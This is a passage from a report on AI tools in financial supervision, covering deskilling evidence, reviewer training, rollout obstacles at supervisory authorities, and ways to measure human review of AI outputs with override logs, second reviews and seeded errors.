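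This trial doesn't refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland. Some of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations in the last period. The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once doctors stop using AI.

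Supervisors would usually be like the Polish doctors, since they would keep the tool and work without it only on some tasks or during an outage. If the fall in the doctors' performance was real, it may have happened because they paid less attention more than because they lost knowledge. That would be easier to reverse, but supervisors who aren't paying attention would still miss problems.

### Evidence from office work

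Spotting growths on a moving image has little in common with reading a bank's recovery plan. The work of programmers, lawyers and other office workers is closer to supervision, but most studies of it cover only hours or weeks.

Shen and Tamkin asked 52 software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library, with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant then scored about 50% on a test without it, compared with 67% for the others, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026). *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that they did not save a significant amount of time either. In experiments by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, people who lost access to an assistant after about ten minutes solved fewer arithmetic and reading problems than people who had never had it, and gave up more often.

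Contractor and Reyes found the opposite. Their 211 participants studied an unfamiliar topic, some of them with AI. Those who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it, and most of this gain remained a week later.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares these experiments and suggests why they disagree. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the losses were concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. In Contractor and Reyes's, people who used AI to explain concepts kept their gains, while those who had it write text for them lost theirs. An experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), had similar, though tentative, results. Learning depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. But people chose how to use the AI,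 and those who ask for explanations may simply be keener to learn.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that results like those of Liu and colleagues and of Shen and Tamkin don't by themselves establish lasting skill loss. A test taken minutes after a tool is removed doesn't show that a supervisor will forget how to read a balance sheet.

Riva and colleagues summarise one longer experiment that resembles supervisory work more closely. Autor and colleagues studied 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms for three months. An AI drafting assistant improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'. At the end, the lawyers marked up a draft without using AI, which is much like reviewing one. The senior lawyers had gained from their time with the tool, but the juniors on average had not. A manager who looked only at the drafts written with AI would have concluded that the juniors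 had learned the most.

Surveys and interviews provide little evidence on whether people lose skills. In a survey of 319 knowledge workers that Riva and colleagues cite, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, but they were describing their own habits. Some junior recruiters interviewed for the study *Resume-ing Control* (2026) feared that they could no longer do parts of their job without AI, but this may reflect lower confidence as much as lower skill.

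### Do tools free time for judgement?

Machado expects AI to let supervisors spend less time assembling information and more time challenging analyses and conclusions. On this view, the tools could make supervisors more skilled, because they would practise the difficult part of the job more often.

This is partly true. A supervisor loses nothing of value when she stops copying figures from one system to another. The senior patent lawyers became better at reviewing, and Riva and colleagues also cite a study of customer-support agents who kept some of their productivity gains when their AI assistant was out of service. This may be because the assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations and showed the other agents how the best ones worked.

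One weakness of the argument is that supervisors won't necessarily spend the saved time on judgement. A full review already takes up much of that time, and a manager may use the rest to assign each supervisor more banks.

People often form judgements while they assemble information. An inspector who has read 200 credit files knows what an ordinary weak file looks like, so she notices when one is strange. If a tool reads the files and gives her a table, she has more time to study the table but less experience to judge it by. Before handing a step to a tool, an authority can ask its supervisors what they have noticed about banks while doing that step by hand. They will usually have noticed nothing while copying figures, but they may have noticed a lot while reading board minutes.

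### How junior supervisors learn the job

Junior supervisors may never acquire the skills that experienced supervisors could lose. Riva and colleagues cite a proposal to call this "never-skilling", to distinguish it from deskilling.

Many professionals learn by doing routine work. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how a junior lawyer drafts a memorandum, a senior lawyer marks it up extensively, and the junior revises it. Junior supervisors learn to write findings in a similar way. If a tool writes the first draft, the senior supervisor corrects the tool's work instead of the junior's. Her comments no longer teach anyone, because the junior didn't make the mistakes and the model normally doesn't learn from the corrections.

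The simplest remedy is to reserve some cases for juniors to do without the tool. This may take less time than managers expect. In the earlier recovery plan example, the tool saved a supervisor only 50 minutes if she reviewed its output properly, so doing ten plans a year by hand would add just over eight hours. Juniors will be slower, but they learn during the extra time. The reserved cases should include difficult ones, because juniors who assess only simple banks won't learn to assess complex ones.

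Rotating junior supervisors between teams can also help. On an inspection, a junior reads original credit files and hears how bankers explain them. She could also spend a few weeks writing reference answers with the team that tests the tool, which would teach her to judge cases unaided and show her where the tool goes wrong. Rotation works badly if each new team gives her its easiest work, or if every team uses the same tool for the same step.

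A third option is to have juniors explain their conclusions aloud. A junior might spend ten minutes telling two colleagues why she thinks a plan is unrealistic, without looking at the tool's output, and then answer their questions. If she has copied the tool's reasoning, she will probably get stuck when someone asks what would change her mind. This takes little time, but it favours confident speakers and doesn't show that she would have found the problem herself. None of the studies above tested it.

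The authority can also change how the tool responds to juniors. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment with almost 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to an AI tutor improved grades in practice sessions by 48%, but after losing access, these students did 17% worse in an exam than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided this loss. A document checker could prompt a junior to list the obstacles she sees before it shows its own list.

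### A training sequence

Together, these findings suggest that supervisors should learn to judge cases first and use the tool afterwards. A programme could have four stages:

| Stage | What the supervisor does | When she moves on |
|---|---|---|
| Cases without the tool | Assesses closed files and writes a rating with reasons, which an expert marks up | Her ratings match the experts' about as often as the experts' match each other's |
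| Cases with known tool errors | Reviews a mix of correct and wrong outputs, learns the answer after each, and defends her overrides to a colleague who plays the manager | She finds most serious errors, including omissions, and leaves correct outputs alone |
| Supervised use | Writes down her own view of live cases and then reviews the tool's output; a mentor reworks her first ten cases and then one in five | The mentor has reworked at least 20 cases and trusts her to work alone |
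| Refreshers | Does a few cases without the tool and a few with recent tool errors, twice a year and after major updates | She continues for as long as she reviews outputs |

The second stage needs correct outputs as well as wrong ones, because a supervisor who expects an error every time may learn to reject everything. Errors from the authority's own tests are better than invented ones, since they show how the tool fails in practice. This stage is also a good time to teach error rates, using the tool's real results.

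Riva and colleagues likewise propose that people who are still learning try a task themselves before using AI, but they present this as an idea to test and warn that outside of learning it may only slow work down. Experienced supervisors could therefore take a short test and start at the second stage.

Nobody knows how often refreshers are needed. The fall in Poland appeared within about three months. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that once a year may not be often enough. Two half-days a year for 200 reviewers would take 200 working days, or about one full-time post. Riva and colleagues recommend using tests of unassisted skill to monitor the organisation, not to screen individuals. If the results affected promotions, supervisors would prepare for the test, and the authority would learn little about their everyday skills.

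### What authorities do now

Machado says the ECB tries to prevent deskilling through targeted training, communities in which developers share good practice, and sandboxes where teams can experiment safely and reproduce results. Supervisors also work with data scientists in the Virtual Lab. Boeddu and colleagues report that several authorities in emerging and developing economies put technical expertise inside supervisory teams.

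Sandboxes and joint work should help supervisors learn where a tool fails. An inspector who sits next to a data scientist learns which documents the tool can't read, while the data scientist learns which omissions matter. But a lone specialist in a team of supervisors has nobody nearby to check his work. Developer communities mainly serve the people who build tools. These measures may not give supervisors practice in judging cases without the tool. The targeted training might, but Machado doesn't describe its content.

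He also gives no results, such as whether trained supervisors catch more errors. The closest evidence comes from a study outside finance, cited by Riva and colleagues, in which sandbox experiments helped an international service organisation learn what generative AI could do and what its risks were. This supports using sandboxes to get to know a tool, but the study did not examine whether staff kept their own skills. An authority could test its own programme by training half of its reviewers a few months before the other half. In between, it would give both groups the same cases, some with the tool and some without.

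## Rolling out the tools, and what holds authorities back

Even a thoroughly tested tool with well-trained reviewers can end up with nobody using it or nobody accountable for it. Bringing a tool into daily work takes seven steps. The authority names one owner for the tool and another for the decision, fixes the data, settles confidentiality and hosting, involves users in testing, sets aside time for review, starts with one team, and finally extends the tool or stops using it.

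An authority that oversees 300 payment firms, for example, might want a tool to read their auditors' annual reports and grade how well each firm complies with the rules.

### An owner for the tool and an owner for the decision

The tool's owner, who might be the head of the data unit, is responsible for whether the tool works. This person approves new versions, keeps the test results and can switch the tool off. Responsibility for what the authority does to a firm after reading the tool's grade lies with the decision's owner. This might be the head of payments supervision, who decides how closely supervisors must check a grade before acting on it.

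Boeddu and colleagues similarly say that organisations are accountable for the AI systems they run and that supervisors are responsible for justifying their own decisions. Of the 27 authorities in their survey, 93% named a clear framework for governance and risk management as one of their top three concerns in governing AI.

If nobody holds these two roles, each side can assume that the other has checked. For example, the vendor might update the model in March, making the grades slightly milder. The data unit sees that the average has moved but can't tell whether the firms have improved. Supervisors could tell, but each sees only a few firms. With two owners, the one in the data unit has to report the change, and the one in supervision has to have a sample of reports graded again by hand. Each also needs the power to refuse a tool alone, so that the owner in supervision can decline to rely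 on one that passes its tests and the owner in the data unit can withdraw one that supervisors like.

### Data, confidentiality and hosting

The auditors' reports may be spread across a shared folder, supervisors' mailboxes and an old case system that spells firms' names differently. If the authority launches the tool with the reports in this state, the tool will sometimes grade last year's report or miss an annex, and supervisors will blame the model. Before launch, the authority needs one complete, current and readable set of the documents this tool uses, and someone to keep it that way. It doesn't need to clean up all its data first, which could take years.

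Authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that the AI tools already in daily use are part of well-established processes with reliable data. One had added an outlier-detection model to a monitoring process that had run for several years. Another had built a chatbot to answer questions about a risk-assessment method it had already tried out. The ECB also began with unified databases, document stores and internal platforms before it used AI on a large scale.

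Next, the authority has to decide which documents the tool may process and where. If it leaves this until the end, its lawyers may stop a tool that a team has spent a year building. One authority in the World Bank study could not fully explore generative AI because it did not know where the cloud provider would store its data. Brazil's central bank had to change its rules before it could process data outside its own systems.

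The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science department, solved this problem by sorting documents by sensitivity. *The Proof Is in the Eating* (De Longueville, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes the JRC's platform, GPT@JRC, which gives staff a choice of language models. The JRC runs open models on its own hardware. Commercial models run in a European cloud, under contracts that stop the providers from storing or reusing the data. Sensitive documents never go to the cloud, so staff can use only the open models for them. The JRC built the platform from separate parts, so it can replace a model without rebuilding the rest.

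### Users, review time and the first team

Supervisors should try the tool while its developers can still change it. Otherwise, it may produce grades on a scale the payments team doesn't use, or save them in a file, leaving supervisors to copy them into their case system by hand. Some authorities that hired outside developers received prototypes poorly suited to daily work.

Several authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that few staff used new tools when these were optional and separate from existing processes. An authority can encourage use by building the tool into the process, for example by showing its grade on the form where supervisors write their assessment. But this also makes a wrong grade harder to ignore, so the authority should do it only after the tool has passed its tests.

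The authority also has to reserve time for review in its work plan. If a supervisor needs three hours to assess an auditor's report by hand and half that to review the tool's output properly, 300 reports a year still take 450 hours. The budget has to cover retesting the tool as well as building it. CGAP cites the Cambridge SupTech Lab's 2025 report, in which 36% of authorities had no dedicated suptech budget.

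Starting with one team limits the damage from early mistakes. If the tool misreads one audit firm's grading scale, the authority would rather find out when the tool covers 40 payment firms than when it covers 300. The JRC admitted users to its platform in weekly waves and gave each wave basic guidance. More than 500 JRC staff used the prototype before the JRC opened the platform to other EU institutions, and the platform had over 12,000 users by November 2024.

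The JRC admitted people in the order they applied. This suits a platform for experiments, but the most enthusiastic people tend to get in first. An authority that wants to know how well a tool will work in ordinary use should choose a team with a normal workload, including a few people who doubt it will help.

Before the first team starts, the two owners should agree on a date for deciding whether to continue, and on the results that would make them stop. Without a date, a trial can become permanent because supervisors come to depend on the tool and nobody wants to take it away. South Africa's two main financial supervisors move a tool into full use only if it has proved effective and sustainable. To make stopping possible, the contract should let the authority take its data elsewhere, and supervisors must still be able to grade a report by hand. Extending the tool to insurers' reports would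 require new tests, since those reports look different.

### What the limiting-factor claim would mean

Most of these steps concern people, files and rules, which suggests that the organisation may now limit what AI tools achieve in supervision more than the model does. CGAP comes close to this view when it says that effective adoption in emerging markets is "not merely an IT issue" and requires a change of culture.

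If the claim is right, the same model should produce different results at different authorities, and a better model should make little difference where data, skills or clear responsibility are lacking.

Some invented figures for the payment firms show how this could happen. The tool can find and read 60% of the relevant pages, the model recognises 80% of the weaknesses on those pages, and supervisors include 90% of the recognised weaknesses in their final assessments. If weaknesses are spread evenly across the pages, about 43% of them (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9) end up in an assessment. The table shows what happens if the authority repairs its files so that the tool can read 95% of the pages, buys a model that recognises 95% of the weaknesses, or does both.

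| Weaknesses that reach the final assessment | Current model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Files as they are | 43% | 51% |
| Repaired files | 68% | 81% |

Repairing the files adds 25 percentage points and buying the better model adds only 8, so the files are the bigger limit here. Once the files are in order, the better model adds 13 points, so an authority that has done its organisational work gains more from a better model than one that has not. Whether the files or the model limit an authority more depends on the current state of both, and this can change within a year.

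### Evidence for the claim

When Prenio asked authorities what made it hard to experiment with, develop or use generative AI, they most often named outdated IT systems, data security and a lack of technical skills. Many also named difficulty getting access to the technology, which may reflect the cost of giving it to all supervisors. Some were still unsure what they would use it for.

The World Bank survey by Boeddu and colleagues had similar results for emerging and developing economies. Each authority could name up to five obstacles to using AI in supervision.

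| Obstacle | African authorities (17) | Other authorities (10) | All (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and security | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Skills gaps and workforce readiness | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Training, testing, explaining and governing AI models | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Fitting AI into existing technology and processes | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Finding reliable suppliers | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Access to high-quality data | 8 | 3 | 11 |

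The Cambridge SupTech Lab's report, as CGAP summarises it, also identifies budgets and institutional culture as obstacles. In emerging and developing economies, 60% of authorities were concerned about inadequate budgets, compared with 36% in advanced economies. Unsupportive institutional cultures were a problem for 40% and 32% respectively. Among all authorities, 39% called procurement a major problem, so an authority that has the money may still be unable to spend it on a tool.

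Differences in adoption also fit the claim, because authorities and firms can buy many of the same models. In emerging and developing economies, 32% of financial firms report advanced use of AI, but only 10% of authorities do. Banks have larger budgets and do different work, though, and using a tool a lot doesn't mean using it well. CGAP also reports that 85% of authorities in advanced economies use suptech, compared with 53% elsewhere. Its summary presents these as figures for AI-powered tools, but they cover suptech in general, as Starling Insights' *Closing the Gap in AI-Powered SupTech* (2026) also makes clear.

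*Making suptech work* (Gambacorta, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a test. It uses the Cambridge SupTech Lab's 2024 survey to relate how 112 authorities were organised to the number of suptech tools they had. The average authority had about seven tools in use. Those with a dedicated suptech unit had 6.5 more tools than those without one, after allowing for differences such as size, region and type of authority.

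Authorities that combined strategies for suptech, data governance and digital transformation had more tools in use, while those with only one of the three had fewer. The size of the combined effect is doubtful because the paper puts it at about 20 extra tools in one place and 24.3 in another. The second figure is a statistical interaction term, which isn't simply the gap between authorities with all three strategies and those with none.

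These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way, since an authority with many tools might set up a unit to look after them. The study also counts tools without measuring whether they improve supervision, and most of those tools may not use AI. Only five of the 76 authorities that answered the question about AI (6.6%) had fully deployed an AI tool.

The JRC's account is useful because many people had access to the same platform. De Longueville and colleagues observed that gains in speed and quality could vary a lot with the task and with users' knowledge of the subject, trust in the technology and skill in giving instructions. They recommend a small core team of AI experts, with people who know the work in charge of each project. They also say that an organisation has to revise how it manages its knowledge before a model can use that knowledge well.

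This supports the idea that the same model can produce different results depending on who uses it. But the JRC does not supervise banks, and it has not quantified the gains. Only about 10% of users answered its 2024 survey, so the researchers left those results out of their analysis. Their figures on how people used the platform are based on the intentions users stated when they registered.

### Evidence against the claim

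Prenio's survey also contains some of the best evidence against the claim. When he asked what made it hard to integrate generative AI into supervisory processes, authorities most often named user acceptance and inaccurate information. Inaccuracy is at least partly a model problem, though missing documents can also cause it.

Prenio points out that user acceptance won't really improve while a tool gives inaccurate answers. A supervisor who stops using a chatbot after it has misstated two rules is behaving sensibly, and a campaign to make her more open to technology would address the wrong problem. Low acceptance isn't always justified, though, since the bank employees in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored good advice about as often as bad. An authority can find out whether it is justified by testing the tool on the tasks for which people have stopped using it.

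Some experienced authorities told Boeddu and colleagues that testing and training AI models had taken a lot of time and had not been entirely effective. Even the best-trained models made mistakes. The JRC similarly found that language models alone were unsuitable for complex tasks and struggled most where a task required deep understanding of a field such as law or medicine. Supervisors often read text with figures in it, such as a statement that 80% of respondents agreed and 35% of those had no previous experience, and the models could fail badly at summarising such text.

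The JRC's remedy was to give the models internal documents and build specialised systems around them, which takes organisational work. Better models require less of this work, and the JRC's account ends in late 2024, so newer models may already require less.

A model that handles the local language poorly can also hold an authority back. CGAP warns that most leading models were trained mainly on English text and may misinterpret documents in other languages. An authority whose banks write in Amharic could get poor summaries even if its files were in perfect order and its staff well trained.

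A better model can make up for some organisational weaknesses. A model that reads scans well reduces the need to repair files, and one that turns plain questions into database queries lets supervisors manage with fewer programmers. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of authorities in emerging and developing economies that used generative AI rose from 8% to 18%, according to the Cambridge figures in CGAP's brief. Few of them can have replaced their IT systems in that time. Boeddu and colleagues think that ready-made tools helped because authorities did not have to design their own. This contradicts the prediction that better models change little in weak organisations, at least for drafting and summarising. The prediction has held up better for core supervisory work, since none of the 17 African authorities in the World Bank survey had adopted AI for it.

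### Why the surveys can't settle the question

Surveys record what officials believe is holding them back. An authority would have to remove one obstacle and see whether results improve to know if that belief is right. For example, it might replace its old servers because it had named them as an obstacle in a survey, then find that nobody has time to review the tool's output.

The answers also depend on how far an authority has got in adopting the tools. One that isn't allowed to load its documents into a language model will complain about data security but has no reason yet to complain about the model's mistakes. In response to Prenio's two questions, authorities named IT, security and skills as obstacles to exploring and using the technology, and inaccuracy as an obstacle to integrating it into their work. In the World Bank survey, inaccurate output was among the top five risks for respondents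 outside Africa, many of whom were looking at more advanced uses, but not among the top seven for African respondents.

Officials may have other reasons for their answers. Someone who wants a bigger IT budget has a reason to blame old systems, and few people will say in a survey that their own management is the problem. The sources also overlap. Gambacorta and colleagues and CGAP used different editions of the same survey. PYMNTS quotes Harish Natarajan of the World Bank as saying that authorities in emerging markets often lack technical expertise and data infrastructure, but he also provided guidance for the World Bank's report.

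No published study seems to have compared the results of using the same model at several authorities. A single authority could run a smaller version of this test. Its current model and a newer one would each grade 100 auditors' reports twice, once as they sit in its files and once after someone has completed and cleaned them. Supervisors would then review all four sets of grades, with different people handling each version of a report. The results would replace the invented figures in the table above and show whether additional money would be better spent on the files or on a better model.

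### Which tasks and which authorities

The claim is fairly well supported for searching an authority's own documents, querying its databases, and summarising or translating confidential papers in widely used languages. Current models do these things well enough that results depend largely on whether the documents are complete and whether supervisors are allowed to load them. The claim is also well supported for tools that look for unusual figures in large sets of returns, because these tools can't find patterns in data the authority never collected.

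It is weaker for interpreting a rule in an unusual case, judging whether a recovery plan would work, or reading documents in less common languages. A well-organised archive can't make up for what the model does badly. Prenio expects problems with both accuracy and acceptance to grow as authorities try more complex uses. Complaints about accuracy may therefore continue even as the models improve, because authorities will also give the models harder work.

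Large and small authorities face different limits. A large one can afford its own hardware, testers and data specialists, but its documents may be spread over a dozen departments, each with its own system and idea of who is responsible. It will probably spend most of its effort on assigning responsibility and combining data. Gambacorta and colleagues found that larger authorities were somewhat more likely to have at least one working prototype, but size had no significant link with the number of tools in use. Having more staff therefore doesn't seem to be enough to bring more tools into use.

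In an authority with 40 supervisors, the two owners may share an office, and one person can put the files in order within weeks. Its main difficulty is that testing a tool and negotiating a contract take about as long for 30 firms as for 300. If this initial work takes 600 hours and the tool saves an hour and a half per report, an authority with 300 firms would recover the time in 16 months, while one with 30 firms would need more than 13 years.

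A small authority also depends more on suppliers, whose claims it may be unable to check. Nine of the 17 African authorities in the World Bank survey named a lack of in-house expertise to assess suppliers' AI tools as a major risk. Gambacorta and colleagues found that authorities relying entirely on outside suppliers were 62 percentage points less likely to have any AI project than those that built their own tools, though this comparison covers only 36 authorities.

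Sharing a tool is often the best solution for small authorities. Twenty-one central banks in Africa and Asia already share one application for banking supervision, and its operators plan to add AI to it. If ten small authorities split the 600 hours between them, each would save as much time as it had put in after 16 months, the same as the large authority. They would still need a few test cases from each country, because the tool may interpret auditors' writing more accurately for some countries than for others. The World Economic Forum (2025) describes another source of help, a programme it runs with the Cambridge SupTech Lab to second private-sector experts to suptech projects. An authority that accepts such an expert should deny her access to files on her employer or its competitors, and make sure that someone on its permanent staff can run the tool after she leaves.

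## Measuring whether the oversight works

Experts know the right answers in a test before launch, but nobody knows them once a tool is in daily use, and the records don't show the errors that reviewers miss. In the survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 63% of authorities found it difficult to measure the value of their AI tools. The quality of human review is probably even harder to measure.

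An authority can combine several measures, because each one is misleading by itself. Suppose an authority uses a tool to draft short assessments of how insurers handled customers' complaints. The tool drafts 2,000 assessments a quarter, which ten reviewers divide among themselves. They spend about 15 minutes on each assessment, or 500 hours in total.

### What the logs can show

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change. It takes very little effort to collect, but the authority should count only changes of substance, because minor edits such as moved commas would make a reviewer seem more critical than they are. A sudden change in the rate is the most useful signal. If it jumps from 3% to 9% in the week after an update, someone should find out what the update changed.

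The level of the override rate is much less informative, because a low rate could come from an accurate tool or from reviewers who approve everything. The table shows two invented authorities with the same override rate.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Accurate tool, attentive reviewers | Poor tool, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the tool | 10 | 90 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 9 | 9 |
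| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Errors that remain | 1 | 81 |
| Seeded errors they would find, out of 40 | 36 | 4 |

The logs look the same at both authorities because they record only the corrections and the override rate, not how many errors the tool made or how many remain. An authority can learn the figure in the last row by placing known mistakes in the material its reviewers check. Only attentive reviewers will find most of these, however good the tool is.

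A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the tool may be bad or reviewers may be rejecting good advice, as the bank employees in the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

A very short review time can show that a proper check did not take place, since nobody can compare a draft with a 40-page complaint file in 90 seconds. But a reviewer who took half an hour may have been on the phone, so a long review time doesn't prove that the check was proper. If the typical time falls from 15 minutes to six over a year, reviewers may have become quicker or may have stopped checking, and the log can't show which. Review times also become uninformative once managers set a minimum, because reviewers can easily leave a file open while doing something else.

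A log of the sources reviewers open has similar limits. A reviewer who never opened the complaint file almost certainly didn't check the draft against it, but one who opened it may not have read it. The authority should record separately how often reviewers open documents the tool didn't cite. If this happens in only 1% of reviews, the team is probably not looking for omissions.

### Second reviews and later events

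To estimate how many errors get through, a second reviewer can check a random sample of approved outputs against the original documents. She should not know who approved each draft or what that person changed. Suppose she checks 100 of the quarter's 2,000 outputs, at half an hour each, and finds serious errors in four. The best estimate is that 4% of all outputs, or 80, still contain a serious error. With so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 200.

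Together with the override log, this sample gives a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers catch. If they corrected 60 serious errors in the quarter and 80 remain, they caught 60 out of 140, or 43%. Because the 80 is uncertain, the true share could be between 23% and 66%. The second reviewer will also miss some errors, particularly if she has the same training and trusts the same tool, so the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

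Later events can show that an assessment was wrong more conclusively than any internal check. For example, an insurer that the authority rated as fair to its customers may turn out to have rejected thousands of valid claims. But such evidence usually comes late, and there is too little of it to calculate an error rate. It is also one-sided if inspectors visit only the insurers that the tool rates badly.

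A bad outcome doesn't prove that the review was bad either, because the insurer may have changed its practice after the assessment. The authority therefore has to check whether the documents the reviewer had at the time showed the problem. It can make this routine by comparing the findings of every inspection with the last AI-assisted assessment of the same firm, whether or not anything went wrong.

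### Seeded errors

To run a seeded-error test, someone outside the review team takes real drafts produced by the tool, puts one known mistake in each, and adds them to the reviewers' normal queue. The mistakes should resemble those the tool actually makes, which the authority knows from earlier tests and second reviews. They should also be rare, because reviewers who find an obvious mistake in every third draft will notice that they are being tested. A coordinator keeps a list of the altered drafts and removes each one as soon as the reviewer has decided on it, so that none can reach an insurer or enter the insurer's file.

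Suppose the authority places 40 such drafts among the quarter's 2,000, and reviewers find the mistake in 26. Their detection rate is 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 50% to 78%.

If the authority had decided beforehand that reviewers must catch at least 80% of serious errors, it can conclude that they fall short, because the whole interval is below 80%. With a 70% standard, the test would have been inconclusive, because the interval includes 70%. A test with 160 seeded errors and the same catch rate would narrow the interval to between 57% and 72%, but few teams could handle that many in one quarter.

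The breakdown by type of error is more useful than the total:

| Type of seeded error | Seeded | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure or date | 16 | 15 | 94% |
| Statement that the file does not support | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| Important complaint left out | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| All | 40 | 26 | 65% |

Even with these small numbers, the gap between the first and third rows is too large to plausibly be chance. The reviewers check what the draft says and seldom look for what is missing, so a general reminder to be careful would be a poor response. The authority could give reviewers a list of all complaints in the file alongside the draft, allow more time to compare the two, and then repeat the test. Finding 32 of 40 next time would be encouraging, but an improvement of six could still be luck.

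The result doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, because the authority chose how many errors to seed. It is also reliable only to the extent that the seeded errors resemble real ones. In this example, reviewers found 65% of the seeded errors but an estimated 43% of the real ones. The two figures are just about compatible, given how uncertain the second is, but the seeded errors may have been easier to find. An invented date that contradicts the file is easier to spot than a plausible misreading of an insurance policy.

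A reviewer who rejected every draft would find all 40 seeded errors. The test should therefore also include drafts that experts have confirmed to be correct, and count how many of those the reviewers wrongly change.

### Is it fair to test staff this way?

Reviewers may reasonably object to being tricked by their employer, because secret tests can make them feel distrusted and waste their time on planted errors. The authority can meet much of this objection by announcing that it plants errors, explaining why, and agreeing on the rules with staff representatives, while keeping secret which drafts contain the errors. It should also tell reviewers soon after each decision whether the draft contained a planted error, which gives them the kind of feedback that helped participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

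The authority shouldn't use the results to rank individuals, mainly because each reviewer sees too few seeded errors. If 40 errors are split among ten reviewers, each person sees four. A reviewer who catches 65% of errors in the long run will find two or fewer of her four about 44% of the time. If all ten reviewers have that same long-run rate, there is a 74% chance that at least one of them will find only one or none. That person's low score would most likely be due to bad luck, so a manager shouldn't penalize them for it.

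Team results avoid most of these problems, although they can hide one person who approves everything. If the logs show that someone never opens a source, their manager should raise it with them like any other unfinished work. The logs are personal data about staff, so the authority has to decide who may see them and how long to keep them.

Preparing 40 altered drafts at 30 minutes each takes 20 hours. Reviewing them takes ten hours, and analysing and discussing the results might take another ten. The total would be 40 hours, or 8% of the 500 hours the team spends on review each quarter. That seems a reasonable amount of time to spend learning whether the review achieves anything. A small authority can spread the test over a year.

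### When to test again

A test result describes one version of a tool, used on certain documents under certain rules. When any of these change, the authority should assume the old result no longer holds until it has checked.

A new model is the most obvious reason to measure the oversight again. The tool may make fewer mistakes overall but make them in new places, so reviewers will be watching for the wrong things. The authority should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine those where the new one does worse, even if its total score is better. It then has to tell reviewers what changed and seed errors of the new kind. Until it has done this, it can keep using the old version or have people check every material output in full.

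Vendors don't always announce changes to their tools. An authority can detect them by running the same 50 documents through the tool every week and comparing the answers with last week's. Language models often vary their wording, so the comparison should cover facts and grades. A sudden shift in several grades shows that something has changed, but the comparison doesn't show whether the answers are right.

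New document types need their own test cases. If insurers start to submit recordings of customers' phone calls, the tool's record on letters is weak evidence of how well it will handle transcripts. A new rule may also make the reference answers wrong. If the deadline for answering a complaint drops from eight weeks to four, a tool that still applies eight weeks would pass the old test, so experts have to correct the answers before anyone runs the test again.

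Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors if half the team is new or each person's workload has doubled, even if the tool hasn't changed. CGAP warns that models can deteriorate over time, and recommends periodic evaluations, logs and version histories. A version history allows an authority to work out, months later, which outputs came from a faulty version.

### What to do after a missed error

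Suppose an inspector discovers in September that a May assessment left out 60 complaints about one insurer. The complaints were on the second page of a table, and the tool had read only the first. The reviewer approved the draft, and the authority rated the insurer's complaint handling as good.

The authority should correct the case first. Someone should reassess the insurer from the original file, without the tool, and check whether the wrong rating was used elsewhere, such as in a risk score or a briefing for another authority. The authority must keep the original output and the review record unchanged, because people will need them to establish what happened.

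Then it searches for similar errors. The same version of the tool may have processed 180 other files with tables that run over a page. Staff could recheck all those that led to a rating or a letter, and a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains further serious errors, they have to check every file. The search should not be limited to the same reviewer's mistakes, since any of her colleagues might have approved the draft too.

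Whether the authority should inform the firm depends on whether the error affected it. If the authority has made a demand or given a bad rating based on a false statement, it should promptly tell the insurer, withdraw or correct the decision, and explain how the insurer can respond. In the September case, however, the error was in the insurer's favour. The insurer will learn of it when the authority raises the 60 complaints, and should have a chance to comment before its rating changes. Admitting an error is embarrassing and may lead firms to challenge other decisions, but a firm that discovers the error for itself has even more reason to doubt those decisions.

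The tool's owner also has to decide whether people can keep using it. If the cause of the error is clear and limited, it may be enough to block files with long tables until the developers' fix has passed a test. If nobody can explain the error, or it turns up in many unrelated files, the owner should withdraw the tool. This decision is easier if the authority has written down limits in advance, for instance that a second serious error of the same kind within a quarter suspends the tool for that task.

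Finally, the authority should ask why the review failed. The reviewer may have been unable to see that the table continued, or she may have had 15 minutes for a file that needed an hour. Blaming her would discourage staff from reporting future errors. The authority would do better to add the file to its test cases and include similar errors among the seeded ones.

### Who checks the authority

Internal auditors are the closest independent check on the people who run a tool. They can draw the second-review sample themselves, seed the errors, and confirm that the authority acted on the results. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires an independent evaluation of every use case before launch, according to Resch's opinion piece in American Banker, *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*. Independent evaluation would also be useful after launch.

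Public audit offices are further removed from the supervisors they review. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that seven federal financial regulators use AI in their own work to identify risks, support research, and detect reporting errors, outliers and possible violations of the law. Most of the regulators told GAO that AI outputs inform staff decisions but are not the sole basis for them.

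That answer would be true of both authorities in the table of override rates. For this part of the audit, GAO read policies and lists of AI uses and interviewed officials. These methods can establish what the rules are and which tools exist, but not whether a reviewer would notice a wrong output. The audit's two recommendations are instead about the oversight of credit unions. GAO asked their regulator to improve its guidance on the models that credit unions use, and asked Congress to consider letting the regulator examine their technology suppliers. An audit of human oversight would have to compare the tool's output, the reviewer's changes and the original documents in a sample of cases.

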